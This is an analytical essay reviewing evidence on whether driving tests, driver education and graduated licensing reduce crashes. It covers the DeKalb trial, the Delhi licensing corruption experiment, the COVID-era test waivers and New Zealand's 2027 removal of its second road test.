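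Failure rates also depend on things other than how dangerous drivers are. In Ohio, 39 percent of applicants from the tenth of neighborhoods with the lowest income and education failed their first test, compared with 25 percent from the highest tenth. Women failed slightly more often than men but crashed at the same rate. In Britain, women and older people have fewer accidents but find the test harder to pass, according to *Novice driver accidents and driving test*, a review for the transport department.

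Driving skill is only part of safety. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) cites a 1974 study in which licensed race drivers had worse records on public roads than ordinary motorists.

### People who fail, and people who practice

These studies can underestimate how well a test identifies dangerous drivers, because researchers can compare scores with later crashes only for people who eventually get a license. In the invented example, 200 of the 7,400 people who passed were high-risk, or under 3 percent. If a perfect test kept every dangerous driver off the road, researchers who followed the people who passed would find no relationship between its results and crashes. In Ohio, about 5 percent of applicants, and 16 percent of those aged 21 to 24, had not received a license, so nobody knows how they would have driven. The records also omit people who never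 applied because they expected to fail.

Correlations also miss the practice that a test prompts. Baughan and Sexton regard encouraging practice as the British test's main function, since Britain does not require learners to take a set number of lessons. They argue that a test only needs to fail unprepared people reliably enough that learners wait until they are ready. If everyone practiced up to the same standard, scores would hardly vary and could not predict anything.

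These two possibilities mean that weak correlations are a strong reason not to judge individuals by their test scores, but a much weaker reason not to have a test. Neither possibility is evidence that a test works. Measuring the effect of having a test requires a randomized or natural experiment.

### Hazard perception tests

A hazard perception test is meant to measure the anticipation that Maycock and Forsyth found important. In a typical clip, filmed from a driver's viewpoint, a cyclist approaches a parked car, and an oncoming driver will soon have to swing out to pass the cyclist. An experienced driver responds when the cyclist appears, well before the oncoming car is in the way. Candidates get credit for anticipating the danger, which is a different skill from reacting quickly.

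Frank McKenna and Jeff Crick developed the method of testing hazard perception that Britain adopted in November 2002. In their experiments, expert police drivers responded to hazards soonest, followed by experienced motorists and then new drivers, according to *Improving road safety by developing a hazard perception test for drivers*, the University of Reading's statement of its own research's impact. Training made people respond about half a second faster.

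Showing that hazard perception scores predict crashes is harder. *Hazard perception testing* reports that a small trial before the British launch suggested a relationship between scores and accidents but did not establish it statistically. In the Australian state of Victoria, researchers compared novices' scores with crashes in police records. The test had low reliability, partly because it was short and partly because responses to some clips were inconsistent with responses to others. *VicRoads hazard perception test* nevertheless reports that the scores helped identify novices who had fatal or serious-injury crashes. For other injury crashes, they did so only among 18-year-old women, and a link confined to one subgroup could easily be due to chance. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, by the British transport research company TRL, cites a 2011 Australian study by Boufous and colleagues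 that linked official test scores to safety.

The Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year British study, began with 42,851 learners and sent questionnaires to those who passed. Britain introduced the hazard perception test during the study, so the evaluation could examine the effect of introducing the test as well as the scores. Helman and colleagues report results for accidents on public roads in the first year, excluding those at low speed.

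| Estimated reduction in accidents | All such accidents | Accidents where the driver accepted some blame |
|---|---|---|
| After the test's introduction | 11.3% (at least 0.3%) | 17.4% (at least 3%) |
| Highest scorers compared with lowest | 9.4% (at least 0.9%) | 15.6% (at least 4.5%) |

Helman and colleagues call hazard perception training "a major success story," which seems too confident given the figures in parentheses. These are one-sided limits, meaning that the researchers were 95 percent sure the true reduction was at least that large. The more usual two-sided interval is wider. It runs roughly from a 23 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase for the 11.3 percent estimate, and just reaches zero for the 17.4 percent estimate. Drivers also reported their own accidents and judged their own blame, and other things may have changed around 2002. A moderate benefit is more likely than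 none, but this study alone does not establish it.

If the benefit is real, screening probably doesn't explain most of it. The lowest scorers among these drivers had only slightly more accidents than the highest, so keeping a few more low scorers off the road could not have reduced the average by 11 percent. Practice is a better explanation, and Helman and colleagues also favor it, pointing to the training videos and lessons that followed the test's introduction.

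The current British test also differs from the one in the evaluation, because computer-generated clips replaced the filmed ones in 2015. TRL reports that the first attempt to validate a set of the new clips compared people with over ten years' driving experience with people who had no license yet. That comparison can show whether the clips measure experience, but not whether they predict crashes. Austroads' *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety*, which summarizes a review for the road agencies of Australia and New Zealand, supports including hazard perception tests in licensing but calls for more research on how scores relate to safety on real roads.

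### Simulators at the licensing office

A simulator requires the candidate to control a car, as a road test does, and can also present dangers that no examiner could safely arrange. Walshe and colleagues conducted their 2022 Ohio study through a partnership with the state that also works on virtual driving assessment. The study analyzed road-test results but not simulator scores, so it cannot show whether a simulator predicts crashes better than a road test does.

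Ehsani and Kinnear (2021), in *Young driver licensing and COVID-19*, suggested using simulated driving to identify teenagers likely to fail the road test. This could save examiners time and spare them some frightening drives. But a simulator that predicted road-test results perfectly would identify dangerous drivers only as well as the road test does. To do better, its scores would have to predict crashes among people who pass the test.

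## Randomized experiments on driver education and on getting a license

Driver education is classroom and in-car teaching for people who do not yet have a license. Enrollment in American public high schools grew from about 200,000 students in 1947 to 1.3 million in 1967 (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009, *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*, a report for NHTSA). Most of the 30 studies covered by a 1964 review reported fewer crashes among graduates of these courses, but many compared teenagers who had chosen the course with teenagers who had not. McGuire and Kersh found "gross errors in experimental design" in all 30. *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) recounts that graduates were more likely to be girls, came from richer families and drove fewer miles. They might well have crashed less even without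 the course, a problem that randomized trials avoid.

### The DeKalb County trial

The largest trial took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, between December 1977 and June 1981 and cost NHTSA more than $4 million. The designers listed over 1,700 driving behaviors, asked safety experts to rate how critical each one was, and built a course around the most critical ones. This course, the Safe Performance Curriculum, took more than 70 hours. Students spent about a third of that time driving, on a closed range and on public roads, and the rest in classrooms and film-based simulators. A second course of about 20 hours, including one hour on the road, covered only what a student needed to pass the licensing test. The same specially recruited instructors taught both.

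The 16,338 participants were high school students who said they wanted a license as soon as possible. Researchers grouped them by school, sex, grades and family background, and a computer assigned them at random to the long course, the short course or no course. Students assigned no course could still learn from their parents or pay a commercial school. *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (De Winter and Kovacsova, 2016) gives the main results.

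| | Long course | Short course | No course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 5,464 | 5,430 | 5,444 |
| Licensed within six months of finishing the course or turning 16, whichever was later | 70.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Crashes per 100 license holders in their first six months (course groups: only those who finished) | 10.2 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Miles driven the day before a phone survey, among license holders who drove | 21.1 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
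| Assigned students with at least one crash by December 1981 | 28.6% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| Crashes per 100 assigned students by December 1981 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 36.4 |

The long course taught students to drive better, but they were no less likely to crash. In a 30-minute road test after licensing, they did 69 percent of the checked behaviors correctly, compared with 65 percent for the short course and 62 percent for no course. The long-course students also got their licenses sooner.

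### Why researchers disagreed about the same data

In the original 1983 report, Stock and colleagues gave results both per assigned student and per license holder. Per assigned student, they found no significant difference in crashes or violations. Among license holders, graduates of either course had 16 or 17 percent fewer crashes in their first six months of driving.

These results are compatible. Students assigned to the long course were 1.20 times as likely as the control group to get a license early, and graduates who got one early had 0.84 times as many crashes each. Multiplying the two gives about 1, or almost no change in crashes per student. This is only a rough check, because the two figures cover slightly different students.

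Lund, Williams and Zador reanalyzed the data in 1986 for the insurer-funded IIHS. They kept all students in their randomly assigned groups, modeled when each one got a license and first crashed, and adjusted for sex, grades and parents' education and occupation. Students assigned to the long course were 16 percent more likely to be licensed than the control group, 11 percent more likely to have crashed and 8 percent more likely to have a traffic violation. Davis studied the long-term effects in 1990 and also found more crashes per student.

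The results "no difference" and "11 percent more" are closer than they sound, partly because they cover different periods. Stock's team counted through the end of 1981, when 84 percent of the control group and 87 percent of students assigned to a course had a license. The curves that Lund's team published cover ages 16 to 17, when the difference in licensing was larger. Stock's own totals also suggest harm from the long course. The shares of students with at least one crash give a ratio of 1.07, with a confidence interval of about 1.01 to 1.14 by a standard calculation from the counts. This evidence is modest because it comes from one of several possible comparisons, and the ratio for total crashes is only 1.04.

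Williams and colleagues reject the lower crash rate among license holders as a test of the course. Williams also co-wrote the 1986 reanalysis, so he is not a neutral judge. They argue that randomization made the three groups of students alike, but not the three groups of license holders, because students decided for themselves whether to finish the course and when to get a license. The six-month comparison includes 76 percent of the control group but only 65 percent of those assigned to the long course. About 65 percent of the graduates had high grades, compared with 60 percent of the licensed controls, a difference Stock's team attributed to self-selection.

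The mileage figures support the objection. License holders from the long course drove 16 percent fewer miles on the survey day than those in the control group and had fewer crashes by about the same proportion, so their crashes per mile were roughly the same. A plausible explanation is that some teenagers got a license because the course made it easy, while controls who went to the trouble of getting one had more need to drive. For the short course, mileage explains only about half of the difference in crashes.

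The 20-hour course was also associated with as large a reduction as the 70-hour course. If teaching safe driving caused the reduction, the 70-hour course should have produced a larger one.

Peck, a researcher at the California DMV, concluded in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education* (1996) that the program brought no safety benefit and increased teenage accidents by promoting earlier licensing. In a 2011 review, he nevertheless saw evidence of a small reduction in accidents per licensed driver, lasting up to 18 months. He argued that graduated licensing, by delaying everyone's license, should shrink the difference in exposure between trained and untrained teenagers, so that any benefit per driver could show up in total accidents. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on a benefit that the DeKalb data do not establish. Some places have also undone the delay by letting course graduates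 leave the restricted stages early, and Farmer and Wells cite two studies in which this increased crashes.

Crashes per student is the right measure for a school board deciding whether to offer a course, although any extra crashes from earlier licensing came with extra mobility, which the teenagers wanted. But a parent whose child will start driving on a fixed date wants to know whether the course makes that child safer. The DeKalb trial can't reliably show this, because it did not randomize anyone after licensing.

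### Two smaller trials and the Cochrane review

In the Australian trial, Strang and colleagues (1982) assigned 779 male learners aged 17 to 19 in Melbourne to one of three courses or to no formal training. Two of the courses combined 11 hours of theory with five hours of driving and six hours of watching another learner drive. The third was mostly off-road driving. Over a follow-up of up to three years after licensing, 42 percent of the trained drivers and 42 percent of the controls crashed. Because the researchers counted crashes only after licensing, earlier licensing could not have hidden a benefit as it might have in DeKalb. But the trial was small, and its confidence interval ranges from 17 percent fewer drivers with crashes to 23 percent more.

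In New Zealand, Wynne-Jones and Hurst (1984) used lotteries at 23 schools in Christchurch to assign places on the Automobile Association's course, which included eight hours behind the wheel. Winning a place shortened the average time to get a license from 300 to 111 days for boys and from 415 to 105 days for girls. In the 18 months after enrollment, 16 percent of the course group and 14.5 percent of the controls crashed. The course group had held licenses for six to ten months longer on average, so they may have crashed less per month of licensed driving. The evidence for this is weak, because only 123 students crashed and the study did not compare crashes per mile.

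Roberts and Kwan (2001) combined the three trials, with 17,965 participants in all, in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, a systematic review for Cochrane, which pools evidence on health measures. The ratio for having at least one crash was 1.03, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.08. DeKalb accounts for 92 percent of the weight, so this is largely the DeKalb result with the long and short courses merged. The interval makes a reduction of more than about 2 percent unlikely for courses like these, but it is weaker evidence of harm because it includes 1.00.

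Roberts and Kwan nevertheless recommended that nobody offer such courses outside a randomized trial. They had in mind a British program in which driving examiners gave 50-minute talks in schools that strongly emphasized the test and included no driving. Assuming the talks made nobody a safer driver, they estimated that if the program raised the number of licensed teenagers by 2 percent, another 27 teenagers might be killed or seriously injured each year.

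Reviewers disagree about which studies were randomized. Williams and colleagues included a Swedish experiment in which teenagers with professional instruction crashed more than the comparison group in their first year, less in their second and about the same overall. Roberts and Kwan excluded it because, in some small villages, the researchers put everyone in the instruction group. Roberts and Kwan also excluded a British study from 1973 in which trained students had fewer crashes per person, but not per mile.

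Later reviews had few new trials to include. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, a review of earlier reviews, found no compelling evidence that high school courses reduce crashes. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* lists an increase in injuries among the Cochrane review's findings, which overstates what the pooled data show.

### Districts that dropped the course, and teenagers who chose it

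Nonrandomized studies cover many more drivers than the trials. In 1978 Robertson and Zador compared 27 American states. In states where a larger share of 16- and 17-year-olds took driver education, a larger share had licenses and the age group had more fatal crashes per person. Fatal crashes per license holder were no lower. States differ in many other ways, so Robertson next studied what happened when some Connecticut school districts dropped the course.

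*Benefits of Driver Ed. Classes for Teens Questioned* (Abercrombie, 1999) reported that in nine districts that dropped driver education, the number of 16- and 17-year-olds getting a license fell by 57 percent, and crashes per 100 people of that age fell by 27 percent. In nine districts that kept it, licensing fell by 9 percent and crashes barely changed. The choice of measure again reverses the conclusion, because in the districts that dropped driver education, crashes per new license rose by about 70 percent. The teenagers who still got a license without a school course were probably those who most wanted to drive, and they may have driven far more miles. The rise therefore does not necessarily show that untrained drivers were much more dangerous, as an advocate of driver education could argue.

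In Louisiana, a driver education requirement reduced crashes by discouraging people from getting a license at 15. From 1993, getting a license at 15 required a 26-hour course costing several hundred dollars, while those who waited until 16 needed only six hours. Licensing at 15 fell by about a third. Crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 percent, though crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose, according to Williams and colleagues. They also report one of the few favorable results, from Denmark. After a new compulsory training system was introduced there in 1986, crashes fell by 35 percent among the drivers it affected and by 17 percent among drivers aged 25 to 54. Those figures are numbers of crashes, so fewer new drivers would produce the same pattern.

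The strongest recent case for driver education comes from Nebraska, where 16-year-olds could qualify for an intermediate license with either a course (at least 20 hours in class and usually five behind the wheel) or a log certifying 50 hours of supervised driving. In *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations*, Shell, Newman and colleagues followed all 151,880 teenagers who got this license between 2003 and 2010.

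| In the first year of driving | Took the course | Kept a log |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Crash with injury or death | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Any traffic violation | 10.4% | 18.3% |

With so many drivers, chance cannot explain these differences. The course group also did better in the second year, when 8.4 percent of them crashed, compared with 9.5 percent of the log group. After adjusting for sex, ethnicity, urban or rural residence and neighborhood income, the odds of a crash in the first year were still 21 percent higher for teenagers who had kept a log.

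However, the families chose between the course and the log. Those who chose the course lived in areas with a median household income of about $60,000, compared with $53,000 for the others. Shell and colleagues could adjust for that difference, but not for grades, mileage or how cautious the teenager already was. The odds of an alcohol-related driving violation were about two and a half times as high in the log group, which suggests that these other factors mattered. A short course, mostly about rules and car handling, seems unlikely to have prevented more than half of such offenses. A more plausible explanation is that teenagers who were less likely to drink and drive were also more likely to sign up.

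A later experiment in Maryland suggests how misleading such comparisons can be. Farmer and Wells offered a free 90-minute course on avoiding skids to a random half of 2,976 teenagers who had just finished basic driver education. Only 234 of the 1,481 teenagers offered the course took it, and they later had 29 percent fewer moving violations per day than those who declined. But the whole group offered the course had 14 percent more violations than the group not offered it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and almost exactly the same crash rate. Because so few teenagers took the course, the results don't rule out that it helped them, but they provide no evidence that it caused the 29 percent difference.

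Driver education may still explain part of the Nebraska results. A professional course may be better than a 50-hour driving log that some parents sign without completing the hours, and the DeKalb trial did not compare those two options or test driver education within a graduated system. But the same Nebraska figures could come from self-selection alone or from a small benefit combined with moderate self-selection, so the randomized trials are the better guide, even though they are some 40 years old.

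### Buying a license in Delhi

These studies all assumed that a learner has to pass the licensing test. An experiment in New Delhi examined what happens when people can pay to avoid it. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) describes how the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, followed 822 men who wanted their first car license. By law, an applicant had to pass a written exam, hold a learner's license for 30 days and then pass a road test.

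The experiment randomly assigned the men to three groups. One group was offered a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a typical monthly salary, for obtaining the full license within 31 days of the learner's license. Another was offered up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons. The comparison group was offered neither. Everyone received a payment for completing the study, and those who returned with a license had to take a surprise driving test. The examiner first asked them to tell the accelerator from the brake, point out the clutch and describe the gears. Anyone who could not do this failed without going on the road.

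In the comparison group, 37 percent got a license, and 70 percent of those said they had never taken the official road test. Men with the bonus offer were 28 percentage points more likely to get a license, and got it 18 days sooner. Faster learning does not explain these differences, since 77 percent of license holders in the bonus group said that nobody had taught them to drive, compared with 49 percent in the comparison group.

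Among license holders, 69 percent of the bonus group failed the surprise test, compared with 61 percent of the comparison group and 11 percent of the group with free lessons. The difference between 69 and 61 percent could be chance, and like the DeKalb figures for license holders, it compares people who chose to get a license. Counting everyone in each group is more informative. The bonus offer roughly doubled the share of men who got a license but failed the surprise test, from about 23 percent in the comparison group to about 45 percent.

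More than 70 percent of the men who got a license hired an agent, a middleman who guides clients through the licensing office for a fee. Only 12 percent of these clients took the official road test, compared with 94 percent of the men who got a license without an agent. The average license holder in the comparison group paid 1,127 rupees (about $25), two and a half times the official fee. Only seven men in the whole study reported bribing an official directly.

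Among applicants who took the official test, driving ability hardly affected the result. About two-thirds of the men who had not started with an agent passed at the first attempt in all three groups, although those who had been offered lessons drove far better. The official pass rate was slightly higher among men who failed the surprise test than among men who did well on it. British candidates who took a road test twice also got inconsistent results, but this was due to borderline drivers, and inconsistency would not lead an honest examiner to pass someone who cannot find the brake.

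Bertrand and colleagues conclude that officials failed people arbitrarily to push them to hire agents, who then shared the fee with the officials. The results fit this well, but the researchers did not observe agents paying officials, and careless testing might also have pushed people toward agents. The groups in this part of the analysis are also no longer random, because it leaves out everyone who hired an agent at the start.

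Driving skill may have had a small effect on who got a license. In the 2006 paper, the men with free lessons were only slightly more likely to get a license than the comparison group, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the version published in 2007, reports that both the men with free lessons and the bonus group were more likely to get a license than the comparison group.

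The experiment did not measure crashes, so it cannot show how many lives an honest test would have saved. Some of the men may have learned to drive properly before taking a car out, and others may have driven very little. But it does show how corruption can remove both ways a test might improve safety. The Delhi test did not screen out people who could not drive. It also gave applicants little reason to practice, because skill hardly improved their chances and an agent could get them out of the test.

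Agents were more willing to get around the driving test than the other license requirements. After the main study, actors approached 224 agents with different stories. Every agent who heard that the client could not drive and had no time to learn offered to get the license anyway, for about 60 rupees more than the usual price. Only half would help a client without proof of residence, and 80 percent would help one without proof of age, both at a higher price. Just 8 percent offered to shorten the 30-day wait, and 5 percent could help someone unwilling to come to the office for a photograph. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials can bend a rule more easily when their superiors cannot check it afterward. A superior can look up a date or a document, but cannot tell from a file whether an applicant drove well or whether the test took place at all.

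## What happened when driving tests were added, waived or dropped

The Delhi experiment showed how a test can become worthless, but it did not measure how many crashes an honestly run test prevents. One way to find out is to count crashes after a government introduces, suspends or abolishes a test. The early American laws and Britain's introduction of the hazard perception test gave no firm answer. More recently, several governments have removed tests.

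### Teenagers who skipped the road test in 2020

In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic made it unsafe for examiners to sit in cars with strangers, so some American states licensed teenagers without a road test. Georgia licensed nearly 20,000 this way before the governor ordered them in May to pass a test by the end of September. Wisconsin let a parent or guardian approve a waiver for 16- and 17-year-olds, and had granted about 50,000 waivers by mid-2021. North Carolina only postponed the test, so teenagers could enter the intermediate stage without it but had to pass it before the next stage.

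There seems to be no published study that compares these teenagers' later crashes with those of a suitable group. Wisconsin parents could insist on a test if they thought their child was not ready, so fewer crashes among teenagers who used the waiver than among those who took the test might only show that parents judge their children well. Traffic fell steeply in the first weeks of the pandemic, so a comparison of 2020 with 2019 would not isolate the waiver's effect either.

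A better study would count crashes among everyone who qualified for the waiver, whether or not they used it. It would compare them with teenagers in the same state who had reached the same stage of licensing a year earlier, and check whether crashes changed by the same amount in a neighboring state that kept testing. The second comparison would account for the pandemic's effect on traffic, provided that effect was similar in both states. Researchers would also need the date of each license, because a waiver lets people start driving sooner, and that alone adds crashes.

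The numbers are large enough for such a study. Fifty thousand drivers would have about 7,000 crashes in their first year at the rate used in the earlier Ohio illustration (14 crashes per 100 drivers). The margin of error in a comparison with an equally large group would then be only about 3 percent in either direction.

Even so, the effect of screening might be too small to detect. Roughly a third of Ohio's applicants failed their first road test, and each failure was associated with 8 percent more crashes. Licensing those applicants immediately would therefore raise the average new driver's crash rate by about 3 percent, and most of those who failed would have passed later anyway.

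A loss of practice could matter more. Georgia waived its test with little warning, so its teenagers had already been preparing for it. In Wisconsin, someone who started learning in late 2020 had reason to expect never to take a driving test. If tests work mainly by making people practice, crashes should have risen more among Wisconsin's later waiver users than among the first.

### New Zealand's second road test

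New Zealand's officials had years to study the question, unlike the American ones. Drivers there take a theory test, then a road test of about an hour before they may drive alone, and a second road test of about 30 minutes for a full license. In the intermediate stage, called the restricted license, they need a supervisor to drive between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. or to carry most passengers.

In February 2026 the government confirmed that it would abolish the second road test from January 25, 2027. Fees for a full license will fall from NZ$362.50 to NZ$282.50, according to 1News' *Govt confirms it'll scrap full practical test, $80 cut to licence cost* (2026). People converting some overseas licenses will still have to take the test, according to SunLive's *Full licence test scrapped for most Kiwis* (2026).

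In its final regulatory impact statement, an official assessment of the options, the Ministry of Transport could name only two other places that require a second road test, Ontario and British Columbia. The test is weak screening, because people who fail it keep their restricted license and can still drive alone in the daytime. It might prevent crashes by keeping the restrictions in place longer or by making people practice.

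The Ministry of Transport acknowledged in a 2025 interim impact statement that nobody had published an evaluation of the test's effect on crashes. It did have a 2019 finding that fully licensed drivers were 23 percent less likely to crash than restricted drivers. The ministry noted that the difference might have nothing to do with the test, since fully licensed drivers have usually been driving longer and may be more careful.

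Internal papers released by the Ministry of Transport (2026) show that in April 2022 it recommended keeping the test. A limited analysis of crash data had found that drivers who never got a full license had higher odds of a fatal or serious crash. *Crash risk associated with pace of progression through the Graduated Driver Licence Scheme* (Walton, 2022) examined this pattern for the ministry by linking license records to crashes in which the driver was at least partly at fault. The figures below are for people who got their restricted license before age 25. They cover up to five years of driving, starting 2.8 years after the person got that license, so they leave out the first months, which are the most dangerous.

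| Progress to a full license | Drivers | Drivers with a crash, per 10,000 | With a fatal or serious crash, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2.8 years | 219,103 | 303 | 33 |
| Later | 46,672 | 387 | 53 |
| Never | 61,641 | 409 | 53 |

The difference between the first and last rows may not be due to the test, because the people in the middle row also passed it, only late, and did almost as badly as those who never did. Part of their record dates from before they passed, so Walton also looked at crashes after people had their full license. The late group still had 27 percent higher odds of a crash than people who had passed on time. If the test itself explained the difference between these two groups, that difference should have mostly disappeared once both had passed.

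It seems more likely that people who get their full license promptly differ from those who don't. Walton raised this possibility but had no data on how much people drove or how often they had failed the test, and so could not check it. These figures are therefore weak evidence for keeping the test, but they are not evidence that abolishing it is safe.

### Does a clean record predict crashes better?

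New Zealand will rely partly on driving records instead. A driver who gets demerit points in the intermediate stage will have to stay in it for another six months. In support, the ministry cites an evaluation from New South Wales, Australia, which found that whether a driver had gone two years without an offense predicted crashes better than an exit test did, and that the two together predicted them best.

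This evidence is less relevant to road tests than it appears. New South Wales dropped its exit test, the Driver Qualification Test, in November 2017, according to CarAdvice's *NSW Govt announces changes to Graduated Licensing Scheme, adopts Victorian model*. The ministry describes it as a practical test, but a former candidate's guide on bhatt.id.au describes a computer test taken on a touch screen. *New Licence Conditions FAQ From 20 Nov 2017*, by the driving school LTrent, confirms that this was the test the state's road agency had found to be a worse predictor than driving records. A two-year driving record may well be more informative than a computer test, but it does not follow that it is more informative than half an hour of driving with an examiner.

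New Zealand's own data suggest that offenses help predict crashes. In Walton's study, 1.1 percent of drivers with a ticket for breaking their license conditions had a fatal or serious crash, compared with 0.3 percent of those without one. But police attending a crash may find that the driver was carrying a forbidden passenger and write the ticket then, so that ticket could not have helped predict the crash. Walton recommended checking when police issued the tickets. As with most predictions of crashes, the great majority of the drivers identified as higher risk, nearly 99 percent in this case, had no serious crash.

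A good predictor also does not necessarily make a good policy. Extending the intermediate stage by six months prevents crashes only if the threat of an extension makes people drive better, or if offenders obey the restrictions during the extra months. The ministry states as an assumption that the threat will improve driving. Offenses caught by safety cameras carry no demerit points, so a driver with a clean record may simply not have been caught by police. About 20 percent of restricted drivers currently have points.

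### The other replacements

The second road test includes a hazard perception part, in which drivers describe the dangers they see. The ministry at first wanted to replace this with a computer test in the learner stage. It argued in the interim statement that computers can show every candidate the same hazards, and cited a study that found only one suitable hazard in every 90 minutes of real driving. A Queensland study had also found that drivers who failed a video test were 25 percent more likely to crash in the following year.

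The government decided instead to move the existing exercise into the first road test, because a computer test would have cost an estimated NZ$77 and used up the saving in fees. The evidence for video tests therefore has little bearing on what New Zealand is introducing. If suitable hazards turned up at random, on average once every 90 minutes, about half of all one-hour tests would include none. The exercise will still come at a better time, before people drive alone, and in a longer test than the one it is in now.

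The longer learner stage has more support from research. Learners under 25 will have to wait 12 months before driving alone, up from six. The ministry cites a review that found 13 to 17 percent fewer fatal crashes among teenagers with 12-month learner stages than among those with six-month stages. But it told the minister it had been "unable to model the safety benefit" for New Zealand, because other places had changed several rules at once. The change would not affect many learners, since only 37 percent of people who got a learner license in 2023 moved to the next stage within a year.

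The ministry advised Cabinet against dropping the test without strengthening the learner stage, according to the Office of the Minister of Transport's *Improvements to the Graduated Driver Licensing System*. The ministry preferred a 12-month stage for everyone under 25. Cabinet chose a weaker alternative, which lets learners shorten the stage to six months if they log 60 hours of supervised driving (about two and a half hours a week) or complete an approved course. The Director of Land Transport, who sets the tests, had advised that the evidence was less conclusive for compulsory logged hours than for a longer stage.

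The final package also shortens the standard intermediate stage for people under 25 from 18 months to 12, a change that was not in the summary of proposals in the minister's Cabinet paper. The Ministry of Transport's *Improving New Zealand's Graduated Driver Licensing System* describes the change as a way to give learners more supervised driving without lengthening the whole process. A learner who logs 60 hours will be able to get a full license in 18 months. At present this takes 24 months, or 18 for people who complete an advanced driving course. Some young drivers will therefore spend less time under the night and passenger restrictions than they would now.

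Another safeguard extends the ban on any alcohol, which now applies only to those under 20, to all learner and restricted drivers. It needs a change in the law and will start later than the rest. The ministry dropped a plan to suspend novices' licenses at half the usual number of demerit points, after NZTA, the transport agency, warned of practical difficulties and some respondents predicted it would lead to more unlicensed driving.

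In its final statement, the ministry judged that dropping the test "is not expected to significantly affect safety" if the other measures accompany it. In its interim statement, it had warned that dropping the test on its own might make novice drivers less safe. There it estimated the direct saving in test fees at about NZ$54.1 million for current learner and restricted drivers, but listed the size of any safety benefit as unknown.

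### Objections, and the ministry's reply

The Australasian College of Road Safety (ACRS), a professional association, supports the aim of making licenses cheaper, as well as the alcohol rule and the earlier hazard perception exercise. But it argues that the government is removing the test without adopting enough evidence-based measures. It considers a short intermediate stage, extended for demerit points, to be behind international best practice. It also doubts that the changes will remove the main obstacles to getting a license other than cost.

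The Automobile Association had wanted a stricter learner stage, lasting 12 months and including at least 60 supervised hours. Thomsen (2025) made the case on its behalf in *Youth road deaths call for bolder licence changes*, calculating that New Zealand would have had 32 fewer youth road deaths in 2023 if its death rate had matched Australia's. That is a fair measure of the problem, but licensing is only one of many differences between the two countries' roads. The government's scheme makes learners choose between the 12 months and the supervised hours. Thomsen still welcomed it, telling RNZ in *Driver licence system overhaul unveiled* (2026) that "time alone doesn't make safer drivers" and that the new rules would encourage practice.

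Critics also point to the failure rate. Mark Revill-Johnson, who leads an association of driving instructors, told RNZ that 40 percent fail the second road test, mostly on basics such as giving way and stopping at red lights. Safe System Solutions, a road safety consultancy, put the rate at 23 percent in its submission to the ministry, but that excludes people converting overseas licenses, who took about 60 percent of the tests in 2024 and failed 56 percent of them. The overall failure rate was therefore about 43 percent, so the two critics' figures are probably consistent. The lower figure is the relevant one because people converting overseas licenses will still have to take the test.

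A failure rate of 23 percent is still high for people who have been driving alone for at least a year. The consultancy argued that these drivers will now get full licenses before they are ready. A clean record also doesn't show whether someone has driven carefully or not driven at all. The consultancy noted that someone could pass the first road test, spend the whole intermediate stage abroad without driving, and still get a full license after returning.

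The ministry replied that everyone who takes the second road test has already passed a longer, more thorough one and is already driving alone. NZTA will also review the learner and first road tests. The ministry accepted that compulsory practice hours would improve safety, but said they would be expensive to administer and would shut out people who lack a car or a supervisor. The Ministry of Social Development had warned that delays in getting a license could keep young people out of work. These are reasonable concerns about expense and access, but they only partly answer the consultancy's point about readiness. If a quarter of experienced novices fail a basic driving test, either the first road test is letting too many people through or the second one fails people for things that matter little, and nobody has the crash data to tell which.

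### How New Zealand could find out

The government has promised a review after three years. It will be hard to separate the effect of the longer learner stage from that of removing the test, because every license holder moves to the new rules on the same day, according to the Ministry of Transport's timeline. If young drivers' crashes fall by 5 percent, the longer learner stage could have prevented 10 percent while removing the test added some back.

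Novice drivers aged 25 and over could help to separate these effects. Their minimum learner and intermediate stages will remain at six months each, so the loss of the second road test is the largest change they face. If their crashes rise compared with those of people who have been fully licensed for years, the test may have been preventing some crashes. The comparison would be imperfect because the demerit rule and the hazard exercise also change for these drivers, and older novices may respond to a test differently from teenagers.

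Researchers should also group people by when they became eligible for a full license rather than when they got it. The government announced the change almost a year ahead, so anyone nervous about the test had a reason to wait. Those who took it in late 2026 may be unusually confident or unusually eager to drive at night.

Ireland is closing a loophole that let learners renew their permits repeatedly without taking a test, according to The Irish Times' *Loophole enabling drivers to stay on roads without taking test finally closed* (2026). About 73,000 learners were on their third or later permit, and 35,000 of them had booked and paid for a test before the deadline. There are no crash results yet. To interpret them, researchers will need to know how many of these learners passed, how many stopped driving and how many kept driving without a valid license.

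### Renewal tests and medical screening for older drivers

Most licensing tests apply to beginners, but many governments check older drivers again when they renew. These checks are easier to study than beginners' tests in one respect, because older drivers already have long driving records and practice for the test is unlikely to change their driving much. Any benefit should therefore come from identifying people who are no longer fit to drive or persuading them to stop.

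The largest American study, Tefft's *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* (2014), suggests that requiring older drivers to renew in person matters more than giving them a driving test. It compared states' renewal rules with their fatal crashes from 1986 to 2011. Where states required in-person renewal, drivers aged 55 and over had about 9 percent fewer fatal crashes per head. In states that did not otherwise require drivers to appear in person, a vision test was associated with a similar reduction. The study found no clear benefit from knowledge tests or road tests at renewal.

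An office visit could reduce crashes because a clerk notices that someone is confused and refers them for an examination, or because people who dread the visit give up their licenses. In the second case, crashes per head would fall because fewer people drove, including some who were still safe drivers. States also choose their own rules, so other differences between them could account for part of the 9 percent.

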